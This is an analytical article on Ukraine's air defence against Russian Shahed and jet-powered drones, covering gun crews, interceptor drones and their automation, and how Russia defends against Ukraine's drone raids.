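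Each group takes orders from a command post, which collects information from higher commanders and other groups. When a drone approaches the group's sector, the soldiers receive its direction, altitude and distance. The reported position is often inaccurate, so they have to find the drone with their own equipment. The gunner then estimates how far ahead of it to aim.

A gunner needs more practice than the six hours Hecker cites, because he has to aim ahead of the target. A heavy machine-gun bullet takes about a second and a half to fly one kilometre. In that time a piston-engined Shahed moves some 75 metres and a fast jet 250. The gunner, Volodymyr, told the newspaper that "firing isn't difficult" but the calculations are.

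Each group may shoot only within a fixed sector, so that its bullets don't fall on houses or hit friendly aircraft, including the Ukrainian fighter jets that hunt drones over the same countryside. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights when Russia invaded in February 2022, so its crews have far fewer non-hostile aircraft to avoid than crews in a country at peace would.

The command post decides which group should act against which drone, usually before the gunner has seen it. In most cases this is per-target or group approval, depending on how many drones the order covers. The crew decides whether the object in its camera is the assigned drone, whether they can hit it, and when to open fire.

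Ukraine hasn't published its rules of engagement, so it is unclear whether a crew must call its command post before firing at a drone that nobody has reported. Serhii "Flash" Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, told crews not to wait for orders when a remotely piloted Shahed is hunting them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Flash warns air defense crews not to wait for orders*. His advice suggests that crews normally wait. He also warned them against careless fire, which gives away their position.

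### The growth of the raids and Ukraine's results

Ukraine shot down about 220 Shaheds over September and October 2022. Kyle Glen, who monitors the drone campaign at the Centre for Information Resilience, told The Kyiv Independent that Ukraine's Air Force was reporting around 400 drones a month before Russia stepped up its attacks in the summer of 2024. He said the monthly number then rose to 700, 1,300, 2,000 and 2,500, and reached nearly 7,500 in May 2026 (*As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*, 2026). Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week of that month.

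Ukraine's interception rate peaked at around 95% at about the same time, which the newspaper attributes to years of experience and the new interceptor drones. Russia then launched fewer drones, but more of them had jet engines. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) counts around 350 jet-powered Shaheds in June and 1,500 in July, and finds that the gap between drones launched and drones intercepted began to widen in June. *Russian jet-powered UAVs are making Ukraine’s mobile air defense teams ineffective* (UNN, 2026) gives a figure of about 2,800 for August, citing a report in *The Times*.

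Ukraine's General Staff claimed to have shot down 4,859 of 6,473 Shahed-type drones (75%) in October, including 89% of the conventional ones and 66% of the jet-powered ones, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). If these rates are right, about 60% of the drones were jet-powered. For the week of 22 to 28 November, the General Staff claimed to have shot down 871 of 1,126 jet-powered drones (77%) and 91% of all other drones, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

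| Period | Launched | Stopped | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night of 26 November 2024 (Air Force) | 188 | 171 (91%) | Shaheds and other drones, 95 of them "lost" |
| May 2026 (Glen, from Air Force reports) | nearly 7,500 | about 95% at the peak | Long-range drones |
| October 2026 (General Staff) | 6,473 | 4,859 (75%) | Shahed types only |
| 22–28 November 2026 (General Staff) | over 1,900 | nearly 1,600 (83%) | Shahed types and decoys |

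If Ukraine's peak interception rate had held for all of May, about 375 drones would have got through that month. About 1,600 got through in October, although Russia launched fewer drones than in May. In the November week, jet-powered drones made up about 60% of the drones launched and nearly 80% of those that Ukraine failed to stop.

All these figures come from Ukraine, which has reasons to present its defence as effective, and outsiders can't check most of them. They also combine different outcomes. On the night of 26 November 2024, Ukraine's Air Force said it had shot down 76 of 188 drones and that 95 more were "lost", presumably to jamming (Fornusek, *Russia launches record 188 drones against Ukraine overnight, Air Force says*). The rate is 40% counting only the drones shot down, and 91% including the lost ones. Jamming may have stopped those 95 just as effectively, but nobody had to approve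 a shot at each of them, so the higher rate is a poor measure of how many interceptions Ukraine's crews can manage.

Decoys also raise the interception rate, because the General Staff counts downed Gerberas and Parodies, the two common Russian decoys, in the same total as downed Shaheds. October's 75% excludes decoys and November's 83% includes them, so the rise is partly due to the change in counting. The rise from 66% to 77% against jet-powered drones is a fairer measure of improvement, though it compares one week with a whole month.

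The share of drones that fire groups shoot down is disputed. Focus' *"Флеш" показал последствия попадания "Шахеда" по огневой группе* (2026) reports that in autumn 2025 Ukraine's command credited them with 40% of the drones shot down, while Oleh Petrenko, who runs a fund attached to the Third Army Corps, put their effectiveness at slightly more than zero. The two may have been measuring different things. Most fire groups never see a drone on a given night, so the success rate per group could be low even if the groups together account for a large share of the drones shot down.

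### How Russia adapted

Russia changed its drone tactics early on. In November 2023, Ukrainian Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said Russia had first sent single drones by day, then groups, then drones aimed at selected points, and finally drones scattered over the whole country, according to 24 Kanal's *Десятки секунд, щоб влучити в "Шахед"*. Russia sent the drones through gaps between defended areas, and they changed direction on the way.

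For a long time Shaheds mostly flew below 1 km, where mobile fire groups could hit them. By September 2025 they were crossing the front at 2 to 3 km, and crews often had to leave them to the air defences around the targets, according to 7th Air Assault Corps' *50% More Shahed Drones Shot Down in the Corps’ Area of Responsibility* (2025). Some jet-powered versions now fly at 5 to 6 km. Ihnat put the reach of the machine guns at 1 to 2 km and of the shoulder-fired missiles at 4 km. Drones above 1 km are also too high for the microphones, by Goffus's account. However, radar can detect drones from further away when they fly higher, so flying above the guns also exposes them to earlier detection.

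Russia also tests the defences. In *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter*, Moskalenko (2026) writes that it returns to routes it had abandoned after losses, to see whether the defenders have left. Moskalenko, an analyst at Come Back Alive, a Ukrainian foundation that equips the army, adds that crews believe Russia times its launches for fog, rain and low cloud. An interceptor drone's pilot has to find the target through a camera, and even a thermal sight can't see through cloud. An air defence officer near Kyiv also described Russian probing to The Kyiv Independent. He said that if 15 drones arrived from all directions, most might be brought down and a handful get through, and the Russians would study which ones did before a mass attack.

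Some newer Shaheds carry a camera and a radio link, so an operator in Russia can steer them at moving targets, including the fire groups. In April 2026 Beskrestnov reported that one piloted Shahed distracted a crew while another hit its truck. He thought this happened near the front or the border, where the radio link still worked.

Jet engines on the drones did the most to make the fire groups less effective. A soldier who fires Igla missiles outside Kyiv told The Kyiv Independent that he can hear a propeller-driven Shahed coming, but a jet drone may be almost overhead by the time he hears it. According to *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past* (Vivdych, 2026), the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, says that a silent final approach may also let jet drones get past some of the acoustic sensors. An adviser on defence technology denied a rumour among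 Ukrainian soldiers that the drones carried an extra electric motor for this.

### From sixty seconds to six

In 24 Kanal's *Чому реактивні дрони не збивають на кордоні*, Kyrylo Sazonov, a Ukrainian soldier and political scientist, says crews told him that they have about 60 seconds to find, aim at and shoot a piston-engined Shahed, and that a jet-powered one is in view for about six. *The Times* gave the same two numbers, though both reports may rely on the same crews. Neither number is a measurement, but Volodymyr similarly told reporters that he has five seconds to fire as much as he can.

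Speed can't explain the whole drop. If crews have 60 seconds against a piston Shahed at 185 km/h, they should still have about 18 against a jet at 600 km/h. Height probably accounts for much of the rest. If a gun reaches R kilometres and a drone flies straight over it at height h, the drone stays within range for a distance of

L = 2 × √(R² − h²)

A gun with a reach of 1.5 km can hit a drone flying at 500 metres along 2.8 km of its path, which gives the gunner 55 seconds against the piston model and 17 against the jet. At 1,400 metres the distance shrinks to 1.1 km, and the times fall to 21 and 6.5 seconds. Above 1.5 km the drone is out of range. The times are shorter still if there is cloud or the drone passes to one side of the crew.

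The command post can approve a shot while the drone is still on its way, so the 20 seconds per approval used earlier don't have to fit into the six-second window. A jet-powered drone that radar has followed for 50 km has been on the screen for five minutes. The crew has six seconds to see, aim and shoot, and faster approval wouldn't give it more. A gun that aims itself might use that time better, and Ukraine has begun to field such turrets.

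If the first warning comes from a microphone 5 km away, the jet drone arrives in 30 seconds, so giving the order takes time away from aiming. Ukraine doesn't publish how many jet drones it first detects at such short range, so it's unclear how often this happens.

### Where more crews stop helping

A drone on its way to Kyiv may pass several fire groups, and each is another chance to stop it. If every group shoots it down with probability p, and their results don't depend on each other, the drone gets past k groups with probability

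(1 − p)^k

If each group has a 30% chance of shooting down a drone, which is a guess for a low-flying piston Shahed on a clear night, five groups in succession let through 17% of the drones and ten let through 3%. Many mediocre chances therefore add up to a good defence. The crews can work at the same time because each deals only with the drones in its own sector.

If the drones' speed cuts p, each group's chance of shooting one down, to 5%, ten groups let through 60% of them, and Ukraine would need about 70 groups along the same route to get back to 3%. If the drones fly above the guns' reach, p is zero and adding groups doesn't help. The groups also don't fail independently, because a bank of low cloud blocks the view of all the crews beneath it at once.

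Jet-powered drones also give mobile crews less time to get into position. A piston-engined Shahed takes about half an hour to fly 100 km, during which a truck on country roads could drive perhaps 30 km to get underneath it. A jet-powered drone covers the same distance in ten minutes, so crews must already be on the route Russia has chosen.

Ukraine therefore has to rely on weapons that can reach the jet-powered drones. Moskalenko wrote in autumn 2026 that fighter aircraft and surface-to-air missiles made almost all of these shootdowns, and Ukraine is short of both. Faster interceptor drones have since begun to help. Until there are enough of them, only the pilots and missile crews within reach can usefully decide whether to engage a jet-powered drone, and they are far fewer than the soldiers with machine guns.

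Fire groups are still needed because Russia keeps launching piston-engined drones and would launch more if the groups were withdrawn. But jet-powered drones now come by day as well as by night, in waves between the larger raids. Serhii, the sergeant who leads the group outside Kyiv, called the Russian tactic "constant exhaustion". A command post that directs several groups faces the same exhaustion. It can also become a bottleneck when many drones head for one area, because its few staff must give every order, however many guns are available.

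## How much of a drone interception has Ukraine automated?

Interceptor drones can reach targets that fly too high for Ukraine's machine-gun crews, and they cost a small fraction of what an anti-aircraft missile does. Most still need a pilot to steer them by video until impact, though engineers are automating parts of the flight. So far, Ukraine has automated much more of the flying than of the decision about which drone to attack.

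### An interception with a pilot

An interception crew has three or four people, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Hunting Shahed and Orlan UAVs* (2026). The pilot flies the drone, a navigator follows the target on radar, a technician prepares the launch, and an engineer fits the warhead. Reuters' *Inside Ukraine's drive to defeat the dreaded Shahed drone* (2026) reported that about a thousand crews were operating in April 2026.

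Each crew works in a fixed zone with data from one radar, which tracks both the target and the crew's own drone. When a Shahed appears, the crew has a few minutes before it flies out of range. Situation centres combine data from dozens of radars and decide which weapons to use. In 2025, crews hunting reconnaissance drones radioed their command for clearance before launching, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian spy drones owned the sky—until Ukraine took the fight underground* (2025). Crews hunting Shaheds probably follow a similar routine.

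The two best-known interceptors, the Sting from Wild Hornets and the P1-Sun from SkyFall, have four propellers and take off within a minute of reaching the launch pad. According to The Economist's *Automated shootdown* (2026), the P1-Sun climbs vertically, then tips forward 90 degrees so that its bullet-shaped nose leads. Fixed-wing interceptors need about 15 minutes of preparation and a catapult, but they can patrol for an hour or more.

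Then the pilot has to find the Shahed. The radar gives only a rough position, so the crew looks for the engine's heat on the interceptor's thermal camera. Vibe 107.6's *Meet the underground squad* describes a chase in which the navigator spotted the target in a corner of the screen while the pilot was still zooming out. Fog or low cloud can make the search hopeless. Borys, who commands a platoon of three crews, told Reuters that his soldiers launched ten times one night without finding a Shahed.

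The pilot usually closes in from behind. The chase lasts

t = D / (v₁ − v₂)

where D is the distance to the target, v₁ the interceptor's speed and v₂ the target's. A Sting at 340 km/h that starts 5 km behind a Shahed flying at 185 km/h catches it in just under two minutes, after flying 11 km. If the interceptor is only 30 km/h faster than its target, the chase takes ten minutes. This margin can vanish. The first type of interceptor to destroy a Shahed, in early 2025, became useless after four months because Russia raised the Shahed's speed from 170 to more than 200 km/h, a specialist at Come Back Alive told Reuters.

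In the last few metres, the pilot aims at the warhead in the Shahed's nose and detonates the interceptor's charge next to it. If he only damages the Shahed, it may fall somewhere unpredictable and explode on the ground.

A person assigns the target and permits the launch, and the pilot checks on his screen that the object is a Shahed before he presses the button.

### Cost, success and the shortage of pilots

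A Sting costs about $2,300, compared with an estimated $35,000 for a Shahed. Reported success rates for interceptor drones vary widely. Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, said that they flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, according to Ukrinform's *Interceptor drones shot down over 70% of Shahed drones over Kyiv*. That is about one kill for every four sorties. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council (2026) gives a success rate above 60% per mission. A UNITED24 Media headline gives 95%, but the article is an interview with a single pilot (Litnarovych, *Ukrainian Interceptor Drones Tear Through Russian Shahed Swarms With 95% Kill Rate*).

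These figures may all be accurate. A flight that finds nothing in the fog is a sortie, but the council may not count it as a mission, and a star pilot's results in good weather are a poor guide to the average. The difference matters a great deal for planning. Online.UA's *Ukraine can defeat Russia in the sky* says that crews need to launch two or three interceptors at each target. If each interceptor has a 60% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, launching three stops 94% of targets. If each has a 25% chance, launching three stops 58%.

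Even at four Stings per kill, Ukraine spends under $10,000 to destroy a much more expensive drone. Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, who commands the Air Force's interceptor drones, said in February that production was not a problem and that staffing was the biggest challenge (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). Some of the best pilots now control their drones over the internet and switch between regions, while local soldiers set up the drones and antennas. A small crew can shoot down many drones, though. In March, two people with Stings shot down 23 Shaheds in one engagement, according to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*.

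### What share of the drones do interceptors shoot down?

Cherevashenko said in February 2026 that interceptor drones accounted for 30% of the aerial targets Ukraine destroyed. The Economist gave a figure of 70% for January, but the two figures probably measure different things.

The Economist counted 1,704 Shaheds destroyed, about half of those launched, and credited the rest of the kills to fighter jets, helicopters and missiles. Ukrinform's *Air defense destroys 9,707 enemy targets in January, including 79 missiles* (2026) reports that Ukraine's Air Force claimed to have neutralised 2,725 Shahed-type drones that month. The Air Force's counts usually include drones lost to jamming, which would explain most of the gap of about 1,000. Seventy per cent of 1,704 is about 1,190 drones, or 44% of the Air Force's total. Cherevashenko's 30% should be lower still because it covers all kinds of drones,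 including decoys and reconnaissance aircraft.

Interceptors' share of kills also varies by place and season. Syrskyi said it was more than 70% in February over Kyiv and its outskirts, where Ukraine has concentrated its crews. Cherevashenko told Reuters that the national share had risen from around 25% in winter to 40% in April. In May, Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs the government's defence-technology cluster Brave1, said interceptors were destroying the majority of Shaheds. A fair summary for spring 2026 is that interceptors made well under half of all kills but probably most of those that required someone to fire at a Shahed.

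### Letting the interceptor steer itself at the end

With terminal homing, a pilot still has to fly the interceptor close enough for its camera to see the target, and then onboard software takes over. The Economist reported that the American Merops, from a company that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded, works this way in Ukraine. The Octopus, which Ukraine developed with British help, also uses image recognition and onboard processing for the final approach, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Better Late Than Never, US and Allies Race toward Ukrainian Counter-Shahed Tech* (2026).

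Such software typically searches each video frame for a shape or warm spot that matches its training images of Shaheds. Once it has found one, it looks for the same object near the same place in the next frame, many times a second. If the target stays at one point in the picture while it grows larger, the two aircraft are on a collision course. If it drifts across the picture, the interceptor has to turn. Homing missiles commonly follow a rule called proportional navigation, which sets the sideways acceleration at

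a = N × V × ω

Here V is the closing speed, ω is how fast the direction to the target changes (in radians per second), and N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If a Sting closes on a Shahed at 155 km/h (43 metres per second) and the direction to the target changes by three degrees a second, N = 3 gives an acceleration of about 7 metres per second squared, which is a gentle turn. Manufacturers publish little about their software, and some interceptors may use a simpler rule, such as pointing straight at the target.

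Homing helps against jamming because a piloted interceptor depends on two radio signals, one carrying video to the pilot and one carrying commands back. A crew member on the ground often has to keep a narrow antenna beam pointed at the interceptor. If jamming cuts the link a kilometre from the target, a piloted interceptor is lost, but one with terminal homing can finish the attack. Homing software also corrects the interceptor's course without the delay of the radio link and the pilot's reaction. That delay is longer when the pilot is hundreds of kilometres away.

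Terminal homing doesn't solve the problem of bad weather, because the software depends on the same camera as the pilot. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, told Reuters in April that Ukraine was working on automated guidance for bad weather. A company commander with the call sign Varshava, whose unit shot down 276 Shaheds in January, would rather automate later. He told Ukrainska Pravda that Ukraine should first cover more routes with crews and develop an all-weather interceptor, "even if, at first, it is piloted".

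Russia has also looked for weaknesses in the software. The Merops attacked from below because its target stood out against the sky, so Russia flew its Shaheds lower. Later the Shaheds began to manoeuvre every couple of minutes to confuse the algorithms, The Economist reported.

### Why jet-powered drones are harder to catch

The Geran-4, a jet-powered Shahed, reaches 500 km/h and the newer Geran-5 reaches 600, according to The Kyiv Independent. Ordinary Sting and P1-Sun interceptors cannot catch either from behind at full speed, mainly because of air resistance. The power needed to overcome it rises with the cube of speed, so flying at 600 km/h takes eight times as much power as flying at 300 and uses four times as much energy per kilometre, which soon drains a small battery.

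Volodymyr Yatsenko, a Ukrainian drone developer, concludes that upgrades can't make propeller-driven interceptors fast enough to catch jet-powered Shaheds (Censor.NET's *Jet-powered interceptors are needed against jet-powered "Shaheds"*). Moskalenko thinks interceptors that fly at 450 km/h could catch them when they turn or slow down to save fuel.

The alternative is to meet the jet from the front or the side, where an interceptor can be slower than its target but has to launch much earlier. Suppose a crew stands 10 km to one side of the drone's route, needs one minute to launch, and flies a Sting at 340 km/h. The crew must get the order while a piston-engined Shahed is still 8.5 km from the point where the Sting would meet it, or while a Geran-5 is still 28 km away.

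The two speeds also add up in a frontal attack. A Sting and a Geran-5 approach each other at 940 km/h, and even the slower Geran-4 makes the total 840. Suppose the interceptor is 100 metres from its target and will miss by 10 metres unless it changes course. The sideways acceleration it needs is

a = 2e / (R/V − δ)²

where e is the expected miss, R the remaining distance, V the closing speed and δ the delay before a correction takes effect. The table assumes 0.3 seconds for a pilot, including the video link, and 0.05 for onboard software. Both values are illustrative.

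| Closing speed | Time to impact from 100 m | Turn a pilot needs | Turn software needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 km/h (Sting chasing a piston Shahed) | 2.3 s | 0.5 g | 0.4 g |
| 600 km/h | 0.6 s | 23 g | 7 g |
| 940 km/h (Sting meeting a Geran-5) | 0.4 s | about 300 g | 18 g |

A small drone can accelerate at a few g at most (one g is the acceleration of gravity), so a pilot has almost no chance of correcting a late error above 600 km/h. Software does better, but both have to correct the error earlier, when the target is only a few pixels wide. If software notices a ten-metre error at 300 metres, the drone needs less than 2 g to correct it, even at 940 km/h. With a pilot who noticed it equally early, the drone would need about 3 g, but people find it much harder to judge such an error at that distance on a shaky video image.

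The jet's hot exhaust also points away from an interceptor approaching from the front, so the target is probably fainter on a thermal camera. An interceptor that misses can't turn round and catch up, so it gets only one attempt. *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia's jet-powered Geran-5 drones* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) quotes a senior engineer at a defence contractor who called interception from the front "a much harder problem to solve". Terminal homing is therefore close to a necessity against jets, though it is mostly a convenience against slow Shaheds.

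### Faster interceptors since August 2026

Ukraine has responded mainly by building faster interceptors. In mid-August, Fedorov, whom President Zelensky had dismissed in July, announced that a jet-powered interceptor capable of more than 600 km/h was in combat tests, according to Censor.NET's *Jet-powered interceptor drone capable of speeds in excess of 600 km/h*. The Alexa Spatium, also jet-powered, entered service on 21 August. It can return and fly again if it doesn't attack anything, which matters because jet engines are expensive and Ukraine has to import them.

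Some upgraded propeller models have also shot down Geran-5s. The STING S and the P1-Sun Jetkiller have each downed only a few. The SPYS, from the Ukrainian subsidiary of the German company Quantum Systems, has stopped at least one by sprinting briefly at up to 600 km/h, which reduces its endurance. Yatsenko may therefore be too pessimistic about propellers, at least for short defensive flights.

Ukraine is short of interceptors that can stop jet drones. Serhiy Sternenko, a former adviser to Fedorov, said in autumn that no effective interceptor against jets was in mass production. Hrytseniuk said that Ukraine was using seven types, that 22 teams were working on fast interceptors, and that the government had ordered well over a thousand, according to UA.News' *Ukraine is using seven types of interceptor drones against Shahed jet drones*. He said it had taken half a year to scale up production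 of interceptors against the older Shaheds.

Ukraine's results against jet drones improved. Zelensky put the share shot down at 57% in late September. On 3 November the Air Force claimed to have stopped 56 of 74, or 76%, according to Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026). The article credits interceptor drones but acknowledges that Ukraine hasn't disclosed the reason. In October the General Staff said that fighter jets played a significant role and that interceptors still under test had shot down dozens of jet drones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*. Dozens can't explain much of the improvement when Russia launches more than a thousand jet drones in a week. The rate claimed for late November was about the same as on 3 November.

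### Automating the whole flight

On 8 June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry announced a system that automates "95% of the full interception cycle", from launch to the destruction of a Shahed. A developer in the Brave1 cluster built it in less than a year and tested it in combat in the Kharkiv region. According to the ministry's *Next-generation interceptors*, the operator watches the tracks, selects a target and gives the order to attack. The system then guides the interceptor to the target, identifies the drone, follows it and destroys it.

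The ministry didn't explain how it arrived at 95%, give a success rate or say how many interceptors the system had launched. If the 95% refers to time, an operator who takes ten seconds to pick a target for a flight of just over three minutes does about 5% of the work.

Automating the flight could still raise a crew's capacity. In the three minutes a pilot might spend chasing one Shahed, he could order nine attacks if he only had to select and approve each target and took 20 seconds to do so, provided nine interceptors were ready to launch. For a country short of pilots, most of the gain comes from automating the chase, and automating the approval as well would add little.

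In a piloted interception, the pilot sees the Shahed before he destroys it and can turn away if the object on his screen is something else. In the June system, an operator still chooses the target from tracks on a map, but software makes the visual check. If another aircraft crosses the predicted position, whether the interceptor hits the right one depends on how well the software tells them apart.

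It is unclear how common this kind of automation is. In May 2026, Hrytseniuk told The War Zone (*Inside Ukraine's Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds*) that Ukraine mostly keeps the human "on the loop", able to arm, disarm or cancel, because waiting for a human decision takes too long. He said interceptors hit far more Shaheds this way but gave no numbers. DroneXL's *Ukraine's 5th Assault Brigade Trades $2,000 Sting Drones For $50,000 Russian Shaheds* (May 2026) describes the soldiers' system as a quadcopter, a thermal camera and a pilot in goggles, and the autonomous interceptor as a future product.

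Both accounts can be true if Hrytseniuk was referring only to the final approach. A pilot who sends a homing interceptor at a Shahed has already chosen the target and then needs to step in only if something goes wrong. Hrytseniuk also has a reason to present Ukraine's technology as advanced, since foreign governments are potential customers.

### One operator with several interceptors

The next step is to let one person oversee several interceptors at once instead of flying each one. Brave1 representatives said that several companies were working on this and that central control of many drones was closer to deployment than drones that coordinate among themselves, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Developing AI-Driven Drone Swarms to Counter Russian Shaheds*. Brave1 says it wants fully autonomous interception with people still in control of targeting. One such project, a "drone wall" called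 DWS-1, was still in development at the start of 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine started 2026 with record anti-Shahed drone production* (2026).

An operator could direct a group of interceptors in two ways. He could assign each interceptor its own Shahed, which is per-target approval at a faster pace. Or he could assign ten interceptors to a cluster of ten Shaheds and let the software allocate the targets, which is group approval. The software would then also determine which drones still belonged to the cluster, unless its designers required the operator to confirm this.

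### Guns that aim themselves

Ukraine's gun turrets range from remote-controlled to automatic. Since 2024, Ukrainian units have used a ground robot that carries a machine gun and day and thermal cameras, and can also shoot at low-flying drones. An operator controls it from a tablet, sometimes from hundreds of metres away, according to a photo caption in *War's next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026). The operator is safer than a gunner on a truck but still decides when to fire.

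The Sky Sentinel automates more of the interception. The Economist's *Robot shield* calls it an autonomous turret and lists it among the guns that Ukraine will still need for short-range defence. Automatic aiming suits guns because the hard part is calculating how far ahead of the target to aim. A gunner who has to aim 250 metres ahead of a fast jet misses by 25 metres if he misjudges its speed by 10%. A computer that measures distance and speed can calculate the lead almost at once and correct it continuously.

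Calling a turret "autonomous" doesn't specify who gives it permission to fire. A person could approve each shot before the drone came into range, as a command post can for a gun crew, and the turret would then only aim and fire. The person could also give the turret standing authorisation to engage anything that enters a sector during the night.

### Plans to take people out of the choice

After his dismissal, Fedorov turned to private industry and presented the "Army of Robots" at a technology conference in Lviv on 26 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches 'Army of Robots' initiative*. He modelled it on the "Army of Drones", which he started in 2022 as a minister, and described it as an "ecosystem" that would invest in companies and test their products with the military. He did not identify the organisation behind it.

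The initiative is mostly about ground combat. Fedorov wants a humanoid robot to kill an enemy soldier within six months and an assault to succeed without infantry within a year. The initiative also covers cheap interceptor missiles and AI-based strike systems (Mediafax, *Ucraina anunță un nou proiect militar*, 2026), so it may eventually matter for air defence. So far it consists of goals and a search for engineers and investors.

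Oleksiy Honcharuk, a former prime minister who chairs an expert council for the Nemesis drone brigade, told The Economist that Ukraine would eventually need walls of interceptors that launch automatically, without teams of pilots, as soon as sensors detect a target. Unlike in the June system, no person would select each Shahed, so whoever switched on the wall would have to decide in advance what it may attack, where, and for how long.

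## How does Russia defend against Ukraine's mass drone raids?

Russia has to protect a territory about 28 times the size of Ukraine, and it now reports shooting down more drones in a night than any other country. Its defence ministry claimed a record 1,336 overnight into 16 November 2026, according to Business Standard's *Russia says it shot down record 1,336 Ukrainian drones in overnight attacks* (2026), and 1,441 the following night, according to Geng's *俄国防部：俄军一夜击落超1400架乌无人机* (2026). Nobody outside Russia has verified either number.

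### What the Russian figures count

Russia's defence ministry reports how many drones its forces shot down, but not how many got through. Ukraine doesn't usually disclose how many it launched, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't calculate Russia's interception rate, though they can calculate Ukraine's from the figures it publishes about its own defence.

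The records also cover periods of different lengths. In June the ministry claimed a record 660 drones in eight hours, according to *Russia stops record number of Ukrainian drones overnight*, a Russia Herald repost from the state broadcaster RT. The 1,441 drones of 17 November came down over twelve hours. The total more than doubled between the two records, but the hourly rate rose by less than half.

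Kommersant's tally of the ministry's daily reports, *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026), comes to 15,800 drones shot down in November, or about 530 a day. That is almost twice the 273 a day that Russia launched at Ukraine in the last full week of November, by the Ukrainian General Staff's count in UA.News. But the ministry named Belgorod, Kursk and Bryansk, which all border Ukraine, more often than any other regions. The governor of Kursk reported 179 drones for 16 and 17 November, according to NDTV Profit's *1,441 Ukrainian Drones Downed Overnight Over Russian Regions, Russia Claims* (2026). Some of the drones over these border regions were probably on short missions near the front, not part of the raids on Moscow or the refineries.

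Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, gives slightly more detail, reporting how many drones headed for the Moscow region and how many of them defenders intercepted close to the city. The December figures come from Fakti.bg's *Russia reports 852 drones shot down in one night*.

| Night into | Heading for the Moscow region | Intercepted near the city | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | about 600 | 191 | 32% |
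| 17 November 2026 | about 800 | 321 | 40% |
| 2 December 2026 | 412 | 124 | 30% |

Sobyanin says the defenders destroyed most of the others further out. If so, the outer defences stopped at most 410 drones on the first night and 480 on the second. The second raid had 200 more drones than the first, and about 130 more reached the approaches to the city. The outer defences may have been close to their limit, or the drones may have taken a different route, but two nights of claims by one official aren't enough to tell which.

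### Detecting low-flying drones

Ukraine's long-range drones carry about 50 kg of explosive and cruise at about 150 km/h, slower than a Shahed. At that speed, a drone takes about three hours to fly the roughly 450 km from the border to Moscow, and almost 17 hours to reach Omsk in Siberia, 2,500 km from the border, where Ukraine recently hit a refinery. A defence that could follow each drone all the way would have plenty of time to identify it, choose a weapon and approve the shot.

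Russia can't track Ukraine's drones all the way because they fly very low. A radar antenna 10 metres above the ground has a clear line of sight to a drone at 50 metres (an illustrative height) from at most 42 km away, which is 17 minutes of flight. Russia's main long-range system, the S-400, can hit aircraft up to 400 km away, but that range doesn't help against low-flying drones, because at 400 km the same antenna could only detect targets at almost 9,000 metres or higher.

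Each such radar covers about 5,500 square kilometres, so low-level coverage of the whole of Russia would take more than 3,000 of them, even with no overlap. A single line of radars along the 2,000 km land border with Ukraine would take only about 24. But a drone that crossed the line would leave radar coverage after about half an hour, and the defenders would then have to guess where it was going.

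Radars are also vulnerable because an enemy can generally detect their signals from 50% further away than the radars can detect objects, according to *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank. Ukraine attacks radars and missile launchers to open gaps for its drones, The Kyiv Independent reports. Russia has a few over-the-horizon radars that can detect objects much further away, including the Konteyner, which Ukraine attacked in April 2024, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Vulnerable industries and the Soviet legacy* (2026). Over-the-horizon radars that bounce their signals off the upper atmosphere track less precisely, so they are better suited to giving warnings than to aiming weapons.

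Russia could fill the gaps with microphones, but it has no equivalent of Ukraine's Sky Fortress sensor network, according to CEPA, a US research institute. Russian military bloggers complain that this helps Ukrainian drones reach targets beyond the Urals. Cost is very unlikely to be the reason Russia lacks such a network. Covering the whole country as densely as Ukraine would take about 400,000 sensors, which would cost at most $400 million at Ukrainian prices, and most of Russia is too empty to need them. The Russian drone developer Alexey Chadayev blames bureaucracy and legal restrictions for weakening the country's air defence, and these may explain part of the delay.

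### Missiles for Moscow, machine guns elsewhere

Russia built its air defence to counter aircraft and missiles. It uses the S-300 and S-400 at long range and the Buk, Tor and Pantsir at shorter ranges, all supported by electronic jamming. The Pantsir matters most against drones that have got past the other systems. According to Army Recognition, the basic model carries two 30 mm guns and 12 missiles with a range of 1.2 to 20 km. If each missile has an 80% chance of hitting, one vehicle would stop nine or ten drones on average before it has to reload or rely on its guns.

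Russia was already short of missiles in late 2025, when the RUSI paper concluded that it was firing interceptors faster than it could make them. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports that Buk launchers often carried only one or two missiles and that crews had adapted old naval missiles for the Osa, a short-range system. Russia has been expanding production since then. In August 2026 the army received another batch of Pantsirs, including a stationary version, according to Fiorenza's *Russia receives another batch of Pantsir air defence systems* (2026).

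Russia gives Moscow priority for air defence. One Pantsir stands on the roof of the defence ministry and another on a tower near the Moscow refinery, where it has a clear view over the surrounding buildings. The Washington Times (2026), citing the Institute for the Study of War, reported that Ukrainian experts think the second came from the front because it has the kind of protective metal case that Russian units use in occupied Ukraine. Other regions have less protection. RUSI's *Ukraine’s Logistics Targeting Raises Questions for Russia’s Rear Defences* describes patchy defences, mostly around large cities, and a lack of weapons for intercepting drones.

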